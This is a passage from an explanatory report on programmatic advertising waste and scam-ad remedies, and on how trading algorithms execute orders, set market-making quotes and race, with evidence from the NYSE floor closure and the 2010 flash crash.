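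ANA's first study followed $123 million of spending by 21 marketers, covering 35.5 billion impressions. ANA found that only 36 cents of every dollar that entered the buying software effectively reached a consumer. Another 29 cents went to fees, and the other 35 cents went to ads that nobody could see or measure, fake traffic and made-for-advertising sites. According to MediaPost's *ANA Finds Programmatic 'Waste' Has Increased 34% In Two Years*, those sites accounted for two-thirds of the waste in ANA's first report, in June 2023. Their median share of spending was 0.8% by the second quarter of 2025, and ANA's November report put their share at 0.39%.

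The fall was clearly large, but its size is uncertain because a share of waste isn't the same as a share of spending. It happened partly because advertisers changed where they bought. Reed Smith notes that in the original study, 59% of spending went through open marketplaces, where anyone can buy, and that these carry more made-for-advertising impressions. By mid-2025, nearly 88% went through private marketplaces, where sellers choose their buyers, according to ANA (2025). The companies in the benchmark had also volunteered to have their spending examined, and other advertisers may still be keeping made-for-advertising sites in business.

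In its latest benchmark, published in August, ANA (2026) found that 45.1% of spending went to ads that were measurable, visible, free of fraud and not on made-for-advertising sites. ANA called this a record, although its November 2025 release gave 47.1% for what looks like the same measure. Weaker-performing advertisers paid less than stronger ones for a thousand impressions ($6.55 against $7.90), but more for a thousand that met the standard ($13.80 against $11.94).

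### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Main cost | Coverage | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved site lists | Staff time and dearer space for the advertiser | One advertiser's ads on websites and apps | Stronger performers in ANA's benchmark used about 19,000 fewer sites and apps |
| Advertiser verification | About $2 billion at Meta, plus up to 4.8% of revenue | Every advertiser, where a platform or law requires it | Scam ads fell by up to 29% in Meta's own tests |
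| Sampling by human reviewers | A few weeks of one person's work per sample | Measures all ads but stops very few | Reveals scams that removal figures leave out |
| Public ad archives | Upkeep for the platform, search time for outsiders | Any ad in the archive, usually after people have seen it | Regulators found scams, but Meta learned to anticipate their searches |

An approved list limits the bidding software to sites that somebody has chosen. The shoe shop's manager could check 200 sites in a few days, and no new site, whether good or made for advertising, could get in unless she added it. ANA's comparison supports shorter lists but doesn't prove that they cause better results, because careful advertisers probably do other things well too. An approved list also doesn't protect people from scam ads on Facebook.

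Verifying advertisers has the best evidence of reducing scams. If opening an account takes only a name and a birthdate, a banned fraudster can open another, and an identity check makes this harder. Taiwan required platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened Meta with a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. In the formula, the fine raised H for Meta. Reuters reports that Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits in Taiwan, and that the company complied. Taiwan's government says investment scam ads fell by 96%, but the whole drop can't be attributed to verification because the government also introduced its own scanning software and a reporting portal.

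Some of the harm moved to other countries, because scammers often target several at once, and when Meta blocked an ad in Taiwan, its delivery software showed the ad more often in the others. Verification in one country therefore looks more effective than it is. An identity check also does not show that an ad is honest. In Taiwan, verified advertisers still produced about half as much problematic advertising as unverified ones. Horwitz rented access to agency accounts for $30 or less each. In Australia, 98% of the ads people saw from Google in 2025 came from verified advertisers, according to Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them*, but the company still removed 602 million scam ads worldwide that year.

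Reviewing a random sample of ad showings can measure how many scams the platform misses. If reviewers examined 10,000 showings and found 100 scams, the true rate would be about 1%, give or take 0.2 percentage points. At a minute per showing, the review would take 21 eight-hour shifts. Reviewers should decide before they see the software's classification, because people tend to accept it. Meta already audits random samples of its decisions, but the accuracy measure it publishes, an overturn rate of 4.1%, counts only automatic removals that it later reversed.

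When staff find banned ads in a sample, someone still has to act on them. In May 2025, Meta's staff sampled Chinese ads and found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month. Over three quarters of the spending came from accounts with special protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague replied that "the revenue impact is too high".

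Public archives let outsiders check ads. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to keep a searchable archive of their ads, which the Commission considers critical for detecting scams, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reports that, after an investigation, TikTok promised to show each ad in full, including its links, and to update its archive faster.

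Outsiders can get many pages and ads removed if the platform has to take their reports seriously. In 2025, reports from Debunk.org, a Lithuanian trusted flagger, led Meta to remove 26,255 Facebook pages and an estimated 5.9 million ads, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports* (2026).

An archive is less useful for measuring how many scams are running. Japanese regulators used to judge Meta by searching its archive for keywords and celebrity names. Meta's staff worked out which searches people used, ran them repeatedly and deleted the scams they found, until they went four days without finding any. Meta points out that it removed those ads from its platforms as well as from the archive, which protected some users. But the searches no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere on the platform. A regulator could avoid this by drawing ads from the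 archive at random, because Meta couldn't predict which ads would be checked.

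## How a trading algorithm decides

A trading firm usually can't undo a share trade once the exchange has matched it, so more depends on what its software decides beforehand than in online advertising. A platform can take down a bad ad after an hour, before most of its intended audience has seen it.

The London pension fund's manager chose the company and the amount to buy, and the fund's broker used an execution algorithm, which decides only how to carry out such an order. *High Frequency Market Making* notes that more and more layers separate the institution that forms a long-term strategy from the broker or software that executes it, and that only the broker or software has a view of the market's next few moments.

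A market maker's software decides whether to buy or sell, how many shares to trade and at what price, without a person ordering each trade. It must keep the firm's holdings within set limits.

Software for latency arbitrage also decides what to trade, but it looks only for offers that are out of date because a price has moved somewhere else. If a futures contract on a share index jumps in Chicago, funds that track the same index are briefly too cheap everywhere else. The first firm to buy them at the old price makes an almost certain profit.

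### Buying 200,000 shares

If the pension fund sent its whole purchase to the exchange in one order, it would use up the cheapest offers in the order book and pay more and more for the rest. The fund's trader might instead set the algorithm to match the day's volume-weighted average price, or VWAP. This is the average price of all shares traded that day, so a trade of 10,000 shares counts a hundred times as much as a trade of 100.

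To match the VWAP, the algorithm buys in proportion to everyone else's trading. It uses trading volume from past weeks to forecast how much of the day's volume will fall in each period, and divides the parent order in the same proportions. Real algorithms use periods of a few minutes, but three periods are enough to show the method.

| Period | Forecast share of volume | Shares to buy | Average market price |
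|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 30% | 60,000 | £10.00 |
| Midday | 20% | 40,000 | £10.05 |
| Afternoon | 50% | 100,000 | £10.10 |

If the forecast is right and the algorithm gets the average price in each period, the fund pays £10.06 a share, which is the VWAP. If news doubles the afternoon's trading, the fund still pays £10.06, but the VWAP rises to about £10.07 because more of the day's trading takes place at the higher price. The fund then beats the VWAP by luck. If the price had fallen in the afternoon instead, the fund would have paid more than the VWAP. Many algorithms therefore update the forecast during the day.

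Within each period, the algorithm places the child orders. Suppose it must buy 3,000 shares in the next ten minutes, the best bid is £10.04 and the best offer is £10.05. It can bid £10.04 and wait, which saves a penny a share if somebody sells to it but leaves it behind schedule if nobody does. Or it can pay £10.05 at once. A typical program waits at first and pays the higher price when it falls too far behind. It also varies the size and timing of its orders so other firms' software can't easily detect a large buyer.

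Matching the VWAP is a modest goal. If the price climbs all day from £10.00 to £10.20, the algorithm keeps buying as it rises and still matches the average. The fund's own purchases also count towards that average, so a fund that did half of the day's trading could push the price up sharply and still hit its benchmark. The fund's staff have to decide whether today is a good day to buy, because the algorithm isn't designed to do so, and the top price of £10.20 is their main protection if they are wrong.

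### How a market maker sets its prices

Many times a second, a market maker's software reads the order book, estimates what the share is worth, adjusts the estimate for the shares the firm already holds, and posts a bid and an offer. When something changes, it cancels those quotes and starts again.

Suppose buyers are bidding for 900 shares at £10.04 and sellers are offering 300 at £10.05. The mid-price, halfway between the two, is £10.045. But buyers want three times as many shares as sellers are offering, so the next move is more likely to be up. One simple estimate gives the higher price three times the weight of the lower one, which comes to £10.0475. Real systems add other signals, such as recent trades and the prices of related shares.

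The adjustment for holdings is needed because a market maker can't choose who trades with it. If several sellers arrive in a row, the firm ends up owning shares that may fall in value. Avellaneda and Stoikov (2008), in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book*, worked out how far it should move its prices in response:

- adjusted price = s − qγσ²(T − t)
- spread = γσ²(T − t) + (2/γ) × ln(1 + γ/k)

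The spread is the gap between the firm's bid and its offer, with half on each side of the adjusted price. The symbols mean:

- s: the mid-price
- q: the number of shares the firm holds
- γ: its aversion to risk
- σ: volatility, or roughly how far the price tends to move over the trading period
- T − t: the time left in that period
- k: order decay, or how quickly trades dry up as a quote moves away from the mid-price

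The first formula comes from putting a price on risk. In the model, the risk of holding q shares until the end of the period is equivalent to a cost of ½γσ²(T − t)q². With risk aversion γ = 0.1, volatility σ = 2 and remaining time T − t = 1, the cost is 0.2q², or 0.8 for two shares, 1.8 for three and 3.2 for four.

Suppose the mid-price is 100 and the firm holds three shares. A fourth would add 1.4 to the cost of risk, so the firm should pay at most 98.6 for it. Selling one would save 1.0, so the firm should accept anything above 99. The adjusted price is halfway between, at 98.8. With an order decay of 1.5, the formulas give:

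- adjusted price = 100 − 3 × 0.1 × 2² × 1 = 98.8
- spread = 0.1 × 2² × 1 + (2 ÷ 0.1) × ln(1 + 0.1 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.40 + 1.29 = 1.69

The software therefore bids about 97.95 and offers at about 99.65. If the firm held no shares, the quotes would be about 99.15 and 100.85. Holding three shares lowers both by 1.2, so the firm offers to sell for less than the mid-price. In the model, this makes its next trade about 37 times as likely to be a sale as a purchase.

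The 0.40 in the spread is compensation for the risk of holding shares. The 1.29 reflects the trade-off between earning more on each trade and trading less often. The discount shrinks as the period runs out, because the price has less time to move. With a tenth of the period left, the adjusted price would be 99.88.

Avellaneda and Stoikov ran 1,000 simulations with the same settings, each starting with no shares. They compared their method, which adjusts for holdings, with one that used the same average spread but always centred it on the mid-price. With risk aversion set at 0.1, the adjustment reduced average profit slightly, from 68.4 to 65.0, but cut the standard deviation of profit from 12.7 to 6.6. When they raised risk aversion to 1, the adjustment reduced average profit much more, from 44.0 to 31.4.

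Software can estimate volatility and order decay from market data, but someone at the firm has to choose γ, because no data can determine how much risk the firm ought to take.

The model also leaves out a large part of a market maker's losses. It assumes that the price moves at random and that the people who trade with the firm know nothing about where it will go next. Real market makers lose money to traders who know more than they do, or who learn the same thing a few millionths of a second sooner.

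### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Suppose a market maker is offering 300 shares at £10.05 when a related price jumps and the shares become worth £10.08. Its software sends a cancellation, while other firms' software sends orders to buy at £10.05. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the market maker loses £9 if any of those orders arrives before the cancellation.

These races are hard to study because an order that arrives too late does not appear in the order book. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) avoids this problem by using the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) obtained using its legal powers. The records include the exchange's replies to traders who lost a race, such as a notice that a cancellation came too late. They cover 43 trading days between August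 and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages about shares in Britain's 350 largest listed companies.

The researchers counted a race when all of these were true:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the order book.
- At least one of them was trying to trade, rather than to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
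- The second message arrived too soon to be a reaction to the first.

The last test used the time the exchange took to process the first message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), plus the 29 microseconds that the fastest firms needed to react. The total was capped at 500 microseconds.

An average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Coincidence can't explain this, because if messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have come within even 500 microseconds of each other. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, though the median gap was 46 microseconds and the average was 79. The races took up less than a twentieth of a second per share each day but accounted for 22% of the value traded.

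Six firms won 82% of the races. In about nine out of ten races, the winner took an out-of-date bid or offer rather than cancelling its own. Two of the six firms also supplied many of the quotes that others took, while the other four mainly took quotes.

The average race was worth about £2 to the winner, and about a fifth of races showed a loss a second later. But market makers have to recover their losses by quoting wider spreads to everyone. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this costs investors about half a basis point, or 0.005%, of what they trade outside the races. On the pension fund's purchase of about £2 million, that is roughly £100.

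They calculate that ending the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. They put the total at stake at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is the least certain, since it applies nine weeks of London data to every other exchange. Even in London, the estimated saving ranges from 7% if messages must arrive within 50 microseconds of each other to count as a race to 42% if the limit is 3,000 microseconds. The data are also eleven years old, and trading firms have kept buying faster equipment.

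A human trader would be thousands of times too slow for a typical race between trading algorithms. If a market maker made its software wait for a person to approve each cancellation, faster firms would take its out-of-date offers before it could cancel them. It could make up the losses only by quoting a wider spread, and then fewer people would trade with it.

Many traders do not need to be as fast. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the volume that others took in races, so a firm can regularly lose races and still find it worthwhile to post quotes. Most trading also takes place outside races. The pension fund's trader can spend a minute deciding whether to keep buying, usually at very little cost.

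### Would batch auctions end the races?

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the race for speed on the exchanges' rules. If an exchange processes messages one at a time, being first is always an advantage, however fast everyone becomes. They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them at a single price. Buyers who bid more than that price and sellers who asked for less all trade at it.

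In the earlier example, the market maker would have the rest of the interval to cancel its offer at £10.05. If it didn't cancel in time, the firms that wanted its 300 shares would still have to outbid one another, because arriving first would no longer help. Their bids would push the price towards £10.08, and the market maker would keep the £9. A firm with a 10-microsecond lead would benefit only if the news broke in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, a one in 10,000 chance.

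With batch auctions every tenth of a second, firms would gain less from speed, so they would have less reason to skip a safety check that delays an order by a few microseconds. People still couldn't make individual trading decisions, since a tenth of a second is less than half a person's reaction time.

Mark Hemsley, then chief executive of the exchange BATS Chi-X Europe, questioned how a batch exchange would work in practice alongside continuous ones (CFA Institute, 2014). A trader whose order was waiting in a batch might miss a better deal if the price moved on another exchange in the meantime.

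Critics also point to Taiwan, whose stock exchange replaced batch auctions with continuous trading in March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than in Auctions?* reports that spreads narrowed and prices became more stable after the change. Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) also argues that continuous trading narrows spreads and increases liquidity, meaning that investors can trade more easily without moving the price. Both publishers have an interest in the answer, since Citadel Securities is a large high-frequency trader and exchanges sell the fast connections that racing firms need. The evidence from Taiwan is also hard to interpret because the pandemic hit the world's markets in the same month as the change.

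Zhang and Ibikunle, in *The market quality effects of sub-second frequent batch auctions*, provide more independent evidence against the idea. When European regulators restricted "dark" trading, in which venues don't display orders in advance, more trading moved to auctions lasting less than a second, and liquidity fell. However, those auctions ran alongside continuous markets, where firms could still race, so the result is a better guide to what happens when auctions are added to a continuous market than to what would happen if they replaced it.

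The case for batch auctions is also incomplete, because nobody has observed the calculated 17% saving in a working batch market. The races clearly cost investors money, but it is uncertain whether batch auctions would save them money overall.

### Machine learning and AI agents

Market makers' software uses machine learning mostly to estimate value. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes how high-frequency traders and some hedge funds predict prices with neural networks and with decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. Firms usually build these models themselves. Other rules, such as those about risk, then limit what the software does with a prediction. No technique was generally better than the others or than older statistical methods.

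The Bank writes that firms mostly run neural networks with a "human-in-the-loop", which it defines as building AI systems with human input. This definition doesn't require a person to approve each order. A researcher who designs a model and then lets it trade is over the loop, because the model sends orders without her approval.

When the Bank published its account in April 2025, firms were also experimenting with neural networks that could run a whole strategy with very little human involvement. Such a network has to decide what to buy, when and how much, and how to respond to other traders. Learning to do this takes far more data than learning to predict a price, and many markets don't have enough good data. A network may also behave unpredictably in conditions unlike those it learned from, and the firm's risk managers may not understand why it has built up a position.

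General-purpose AI agents are even further from running trading. Traders believe that the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep them in work for a while (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*). They have an interest in believing this, but this year's survey of British financial firms suggested the same.

Agents are also too slow for some of the work. A language model that answered in a tenth of a second would take 10,000 times as long as a 10-microsecond race. An agent would be fast enough to manage the pension fund's parent order, which takes all day, but the fund would have to trust it with £2 million. The Bank of England reports that, for now, generative AI has safer uses in finance, such as writing code and finding information.

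### What traders and researchers still decide

People make most of their decisions before an algorithm starts trading. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which examined ten firms that trade with their own money, describes how firms test and approve an algorithm after researchers have built it. Staff run the algorithm in a simulated market, and some firms replay past periods of market stress. In many cases, several departments must then approve it. Some firms require a senior manager to approve every later change, however small.

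Firms then introduce the algorithm slowly. Some begin with small pilot trades, which staff examine closely. Many firms repeat the full review when they take an algorithm into a new market, even if it has run elsewhere for years.

The FCA also found weaknesses. Some firms' records didn't name the people allowed to operate each algorithm. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the supplier to run the simulations, and some didn't properly understand how the supplier had developed the algorithms. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the technology to question what it did.

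Traders can still change an algorithm's settings or switch it off while it is running. A single setting can affect thousands of orders. In the market-making example, suppose a trader means to enter a risk aversion of 0.1 but types 1. The adjusted price falls from 98.8 to 88, and the software offers shares worth 100 for about 90.51. Unless an automatic limit blocks the order, other firms' software will buy them long before the trader notices the error.

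## What human traders added to markets

Software now revises a market maker's prices many times a second, a job people once did by hand. At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) in 2002, each stock had a specialist, a market maker on the trading floor who was responsible for publishing its best bid and offer. The specialists' clerks typed from the opening bell to the close and barely kept up. If a specialist hadn't published a change after 30 seconds, a program published it for him.

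### What automatic quotes improved

In 2003 the exchange automated this job with software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. The exchange began with six heavily traded shares on 29 January, added more than 200 over the next two months, and switched over the rest on 27 May. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used this timetable as an experiment in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2008), a draft of a paper they published in 2011. On any day in March, some shares had automatic quotes and others didn't, so they could separate the effect of the software from anything that affected the whole market.

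As the software arrived, electronic messages for the largest companies' shares rose by about 50%. Hendershott and colleagues take this as a sign of more algorithmic trading, since people could hardly have sped up that much. Trading also became cheaper. The effective half-spread, the gap between a trade's price and the mid-price, fell by 0.17 basis points for the largest fifth of companies, 0.21 for the next fifth and 0.23 for the middle fifth. For the largest companies this was a saving of about 5%, or £34 on a purchase the size of the London pension fund's, about £2 million.

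No reliable effect appeared for the smaller companies. Most of their shares switched on the last day, which left few others to compare them with, and algorithms may not have traded them much anyway.

Market makers lost less to better-informed traders under the new system, probably because their algorithms could withdraw an out-of-date offer before anyone took it. Their revenue per trade rose, although Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition among algorithms to reduce it. They suggest that few firms had good algorithms in 2003 and that rivals needed time to build them.

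The exchange had automated the clerks' typing but not the specialists' judgement. Specialists still carried out most trades by hand and could publish their own quotes whenever they liked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that software does a fast, routine task better than people, but it can't show what would have happened if the exchange had sent the specialists home, as it did seventeen years later.

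### The floor closes

On 23 March 2020, NYSE closed its trading floor and ran on electronic trading alone for the first time, after two people at the exchange tested positive for COVID-19. Software already handled most trading, but people on the floor were still involved in about 20% of the exchange's volume, particularly large or complicated orders, according to Fortune (2020).

Human traders on the New York Stock Exchange floor had two different jobs. Floor brokers carried out orders for customers such as investment funds. Designated market makers, who succeeded the specialists, had a duty to keep trading orderly in the shares assigned to them, and worked both by hand and through software. The Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020) explains that while the floor was closed, the market makers kept working remotely but the floor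 brokers could not execute trades.

In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) used the pandemic closure of the NYSE floor to test what the floor had contributed. They compared shares listed on NYSE with similar shares listed on Nasdaq, which has no trading floor. Suppose the average spread rises from 10 cents to 16 on NYSE and from 10 to 15 on Nasdaq. The pandemic presumably caused the 5-cent rise common to both, and the closure caused the extra 1 cent on NYSE.

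By this method, losing the floor made the market worse. Pricing errors, meaning temporary departures from a share's estimated value, grew by 2% to 6%, according to University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023). Spreads rose by 11% relative to the same share on another exchange, according to Rearick's *Human Stock Traders Still Have an Edge Over Robots at the NYSE*. If the pension fund bought all its shares at half a penny above the mid-price, the spread would cost it £1,000, and an 11% rise would add £110. That is a small sum for one fund, but the rise affects a very large amount of trading.

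The damage was greatest around the opening and closing auctions, in which the exchange matches many orders at a single price. In their 2020 draft, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, the researchers explain that these are the least routine parts of the day and so the hardest to automate.

NYSE then reopened the floor in two stages, which brought back different people.

| From | Floor brokers | Designated market makers |
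|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2020 | Absent | Remote |
| 26 May 2020 | About 80 back, a quarter of the total | Remote |
| 17 June 2020 | Back in reduced numbers | Some back, but barred from taking spoken bids and offers |

The stages help to separate possible causes. If the floor's value came only from how brokers handled their customers' orders, some of it should have returned in May. If it depended on brokers and market makers meeting in person, it should have returned mainly in June. Brogaard and colleagues compared the stages and concluded that people dealing face to face passed on valuable information that algorithms lacked. The evidence is only suggestive, because both stages were partial. SIFMA's *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* gives the figure of 80 brokers, and the ban on spoken offers that NYSE (2020) announced with the June stage restricted face-to-face dealing.

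### Was it the floor or the panic?

The closure came during one of the fastest market falls on record. On the same morning, the US Federal Reserve promised to buy bonds without limit, and share prices began to recover the next day. Any study of the closure has to separate its effect from these other events.

NYSE's own researchers did the least to separate the trading floor's effect from other changes in the market. They compared the month before the closure with the three and a half weeks after it, and found that spreads widened and that fewer shares were available to trade in the last half-hour of the day. The exchange said its floor traders saved investors millions of dollars a day, according to Reuters' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*. But the market crashed before the closure and rebounded after it, so the comparison can't isolate the floor's effect,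 and the exchange earns fees from floor trading.

Comparing NYSE with Nasdaq removes the effects of shocks that hit both exchanges equally, but not of those that hit NYSE's companies harder. Broken supply chains, for example, did less harm to technology firms, which are more common on Nasdaq. Brogaard and colleagues matched similar shares to reduce this problem, but matching can't rule it out.

*COVID-19 and market structure dynamics* (2023) reports that algorithmic trading fell during both the panic and the closure, which it treats as separate periods, and that traders hid more of their orders from public view. The algorithmic trading that remained appeared to improve the market, so some of the deterioration may have come from the drop in algorithmic trading rather than the absence of human traders.

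Some evidence suggests that the floor made little difference. Reuters reports that SIFMA, a securities industry trade body, found that NYSE lost no significant market share while the floor was shut. Market share is a weak test of quality, because many investors wouldn't notice a spread that was 11% wider, and some orders, including those for the closing auction, had to go to NYSE anyway. An article in Markets Media argued that Nasdaq's opening and closing auctions outperformed NYSE's in March 2020. The floor was open for most of that month, so if the comparison is fair, having people there didn't make NYSE steadier than Nasdaq in a crisis.

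Some evidence from calmer times suggests that floor traders helped markets. In late 2006 and early 2007, the NYSE let software execute many more trades automatically, introducing the change a few stocks at a time. Between the month before each stock's switch and the month after, the floor's share of volume fell from 15% to 11%, and trading costs and temporary price swings rose. But the NYSE had made trading cheaper in 2003 by automating its quotes.

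*The Economic Value of a Trading Floor* (Handa, Schwartz and Tiwari, 2004) compares floor brokers' trades on the American Stock Exchange with orders that arrived there electronically. Measured against the share's later price, floor trades came out 3.06 basis points ahead on average and electronic trades 4.43 behind. Floor trades did better for orders of every size. However, customers chose which orders to give a broker, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

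German shares once traded on a floor and on screens at the same time. Theissen's *Floor versus Screen Trading* found that neither system had generally lower spreads, but the screens were less attractive for thinly traded shares, and spreads on the screens reacted more to volatility. If that pattern held in New York, the floor would have mattered most in a market panic, and the 11% would overstate its value on an ordinary day.

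NYSE's market makers worked remotely again from 28 December 2020 to 22 January 2021, according to NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021). This period would make a cleaner test of what they contribute to the floor, because markets were much calmer, but it lasted less than four weeks.

### A closing auction that became easier to predict

*Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) found that NYSE's closing auction, which sets the price that many funds use to value their holdings, clearly improved during the closure. Most investors had to submit their orders by 3:50 pm, but before the closure, floor brokers could add, change or cancel a special type of order until ten seconds before the 4 pm close. The exchange left those orders out of its published forecasts until 3:55.

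Suppose that at 3:54 the exchange reports orders to buy 500,000 shares and to sell 300,000. An investor would expect the price to rise. If floor brokers are also holding orders to sell another 200,000, the two sides balance, but only the brokers and their customers know about those orders.

The closure stopped these late orders. Hu and Murphy found that the share of the final volume that the exchange had matched by 3:55 rose from 56% to 84%, then fell to 55% when the brokers returned. The gap between the forecast and final prices shrank by about a third during the closure. Nasdaq's auctions hardly changed at either date. A panic is unlikely to have started and ended on the same days that the trading floor closed and reopened, so this evidence is more convincing than a single before-and-after comparison.

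The effect on the closing price is much less clear. During the closure, NYSE's closing prices moved about 4 basis points further from the last ordinary trade than Nasdaq's did, which could mean that the auction worked less well. Prices tend to bounce back by the next morning when an auction has pushed them too far, but Hu and Murphy found no significant change in these reversals. From 2011 to 2018, about two thirds of the price change in NYSE's closing auctions reversed overnight, compared with about a quarter on Nasdaq. The published version of *Vestigial Tails?* attributes this to large last-minute imbalances, especially in shares where floor brokers charged high fees.

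These results contradict Brogaard and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because Hu and Murphy mostly measured the effect of brokers' privilege of sending late, hidden orders. NYSE's forecasts would have been just as poor if it had given software the same privilege, and it could have taken the privilege away from brokers without closing the floor.

The privilege may also help explain why spreads widened. Hu and Murphy point out that some market-making firms had floor operations that profited from it, and that the same firms had a duty to quote narrow spreads all day. The privilege may have partly subsidized that duty. If so, the closure could have widened spreads by removing the subsidy, even if floor traders had learned nothing useful from each other.

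### What people knew that the data feed left out

The finance professor James Angel told Marketplace (2020) that floor traders "hear things, they see things, they feel things". It isn't obvious why this would make trading cheaper for anyone else.

A broker might have to sell 200,000 shares for a pension fund that needs cash to pay its members. A market maker's software detects steady selling but not the reason for it. The seller might have bad news about the company, so the software lowers its bid and widens its spread for protection. On a trading floor, the broker can tell the market maker that the seller just needs the money. She has dealt with him for years and will remember if he lies. If she believes him, she can offer a better price because she is less afraid that the shares are about to fall.

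Faster software couldn't have found this information in the order book, because the broker never put it there. He might not want to publish it, since other traders could use it to sell ahead of him. Instead, he tells one person he trusts and expects a better price in return. The arrangement can narrow the spread for everyone if the market maker quotes more confidently, but it also leaves other investors knowing less than the people on the floor. Hu and Murphy object to this imbalance in the auction.

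Dominik Roesch, one of Brogaard's co-authors, says the floor also helped because customers could give brokers discretion. A fund might tell a broker to buy 200,000 shares by the close but to hold back if the selling looked temporary. An algorithm can follow that instruction only if someone has defined "temporary" in advance.

Customers returned to the floor when they could. Before the closure, people handled 9.5% of volume on NYSE's two floors for options, which are contracts giving the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. NYSE reports that this share fell to 0.2% while both floors were shut and recovered to 4.5% soon after they partly reopened. Customers also used floor brokers for difficult share auctions. On the day the brokers returned in May, shares in the car-rental company Hertz and the airline LATAM, both newly bankrupt, opened late after trading halts, and floor brokers accounted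 for more than 27% of the volume in each auction, according to NYSE. These figures show that customers wanted a person for awkward trades, but not that they got a better price.

### Does this apply to high-frequency firms?

Floor brokers worked alongside high-frequency trading firms' algorithms, and sometimes traded against them, but had no authority over them. They couldn't look at a firm's code, change its limits or press its kill switch. The floor was fully staffed on the morning Knight Capital's software failed. The floor closure therefore doesn't show that these firms need more people watching their software.

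Floor traders had an advantage in large orders and auctions, which left enough time for a conversation before the trade was completed. They added nothing to decisions that take millionths of a second.

The closest parallel to someone working at a high-frequency firm is the designated market maker, who also used software. A market maker who learned something from a broker could use it in his next manual quote or in the way he ran an auction. Someone at a high-frequency firm could similarly adjust the software to account for information missing from its data. If she knows that a court will rule on a company's main patent this afternoon, she can lower the limit on how many of the company's shares the software may hold before the ruling. To do this, she has to know something useful and act in advance. Watching prices on a screen doesn't help her do either, because the software already has the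 prices and processes them faster.

### When there is time to think

People can contribute more to investment decisions that take days. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang, Wang and Yang, 2024) describes a machine-learning "analyst" that predicted share returns from company disclosures, industry trends and economic data. The study compared its predictions with those of professional stock analysts, who publish target prices for the companies they follow.

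The machine beat most of the analysts. It did best when there was a large amount of relevant public information. The analysts did better on companies in financial distress and on those whose value depended on things that are hard to measure in accounts, such as patents and brands. That fits with investors' use of floor brokers for Hertz and LATAM, since the past is a poor guide to a company that may not survive.

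Combining the human and machine forecasts worked better than using the machine alone, and it greatly reduced the number of extreme errors. If the machine misses a lawsuit that an analyst has read about, her forecast moves the combined one towards a more sensible figure. The researchers combined the forecasts statistically, which let them give analysts' forecasts more weight where analysts had been reliable. The analysts didn't supervise the machine or decide when to overrule it.

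A forecast of next year's share price is still useful an hour later, so an analyst has time to call the company, read a contract or find out why her forecast differs from the model's. The pension fund's manager also has time to do this before she orders her 200,000 shares. If she has information about the company that the model wasn't given, she should probably give her own view some weight. But the record of the professional analysts suggests that she should trust the model when she only interprets the same published accounts differently.

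## How trading algorithms react to one another

A market maker on the old trading floor could ask a broker why his customer was selling, but trading software usually has only the orders and prices that other software produces. Its own orders then become data for the other programs. Even when every program follows its instructions correctly, the market can behave in ways that none of their owners wanted.

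### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share indices that were already down over 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint report on this "flash crash" that autumn. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of the report's summary.

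The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Investors were worried about Greek government debt, and prices had been falling all day. A mutual fund company decided to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. It used an algorithm that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute. Unlike the London pension fund's algorithm, which had a top price and a whole day to finish, this one took no account of price or time.

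| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:30 pm | Buy orders for the E-mini are down to $2.65 billion, from nearly $6 billion that morning |
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
| By 2:41 | High-frequency traders, who are among the buyers, hold about 3,300 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | They sell about 2,000 contracts, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
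| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises |
| About 2:51 | The algorithm stops selling |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the fall |

When the pause began, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left. At its average pace until then, the algorithm alone could have filled them in less than half a minute.

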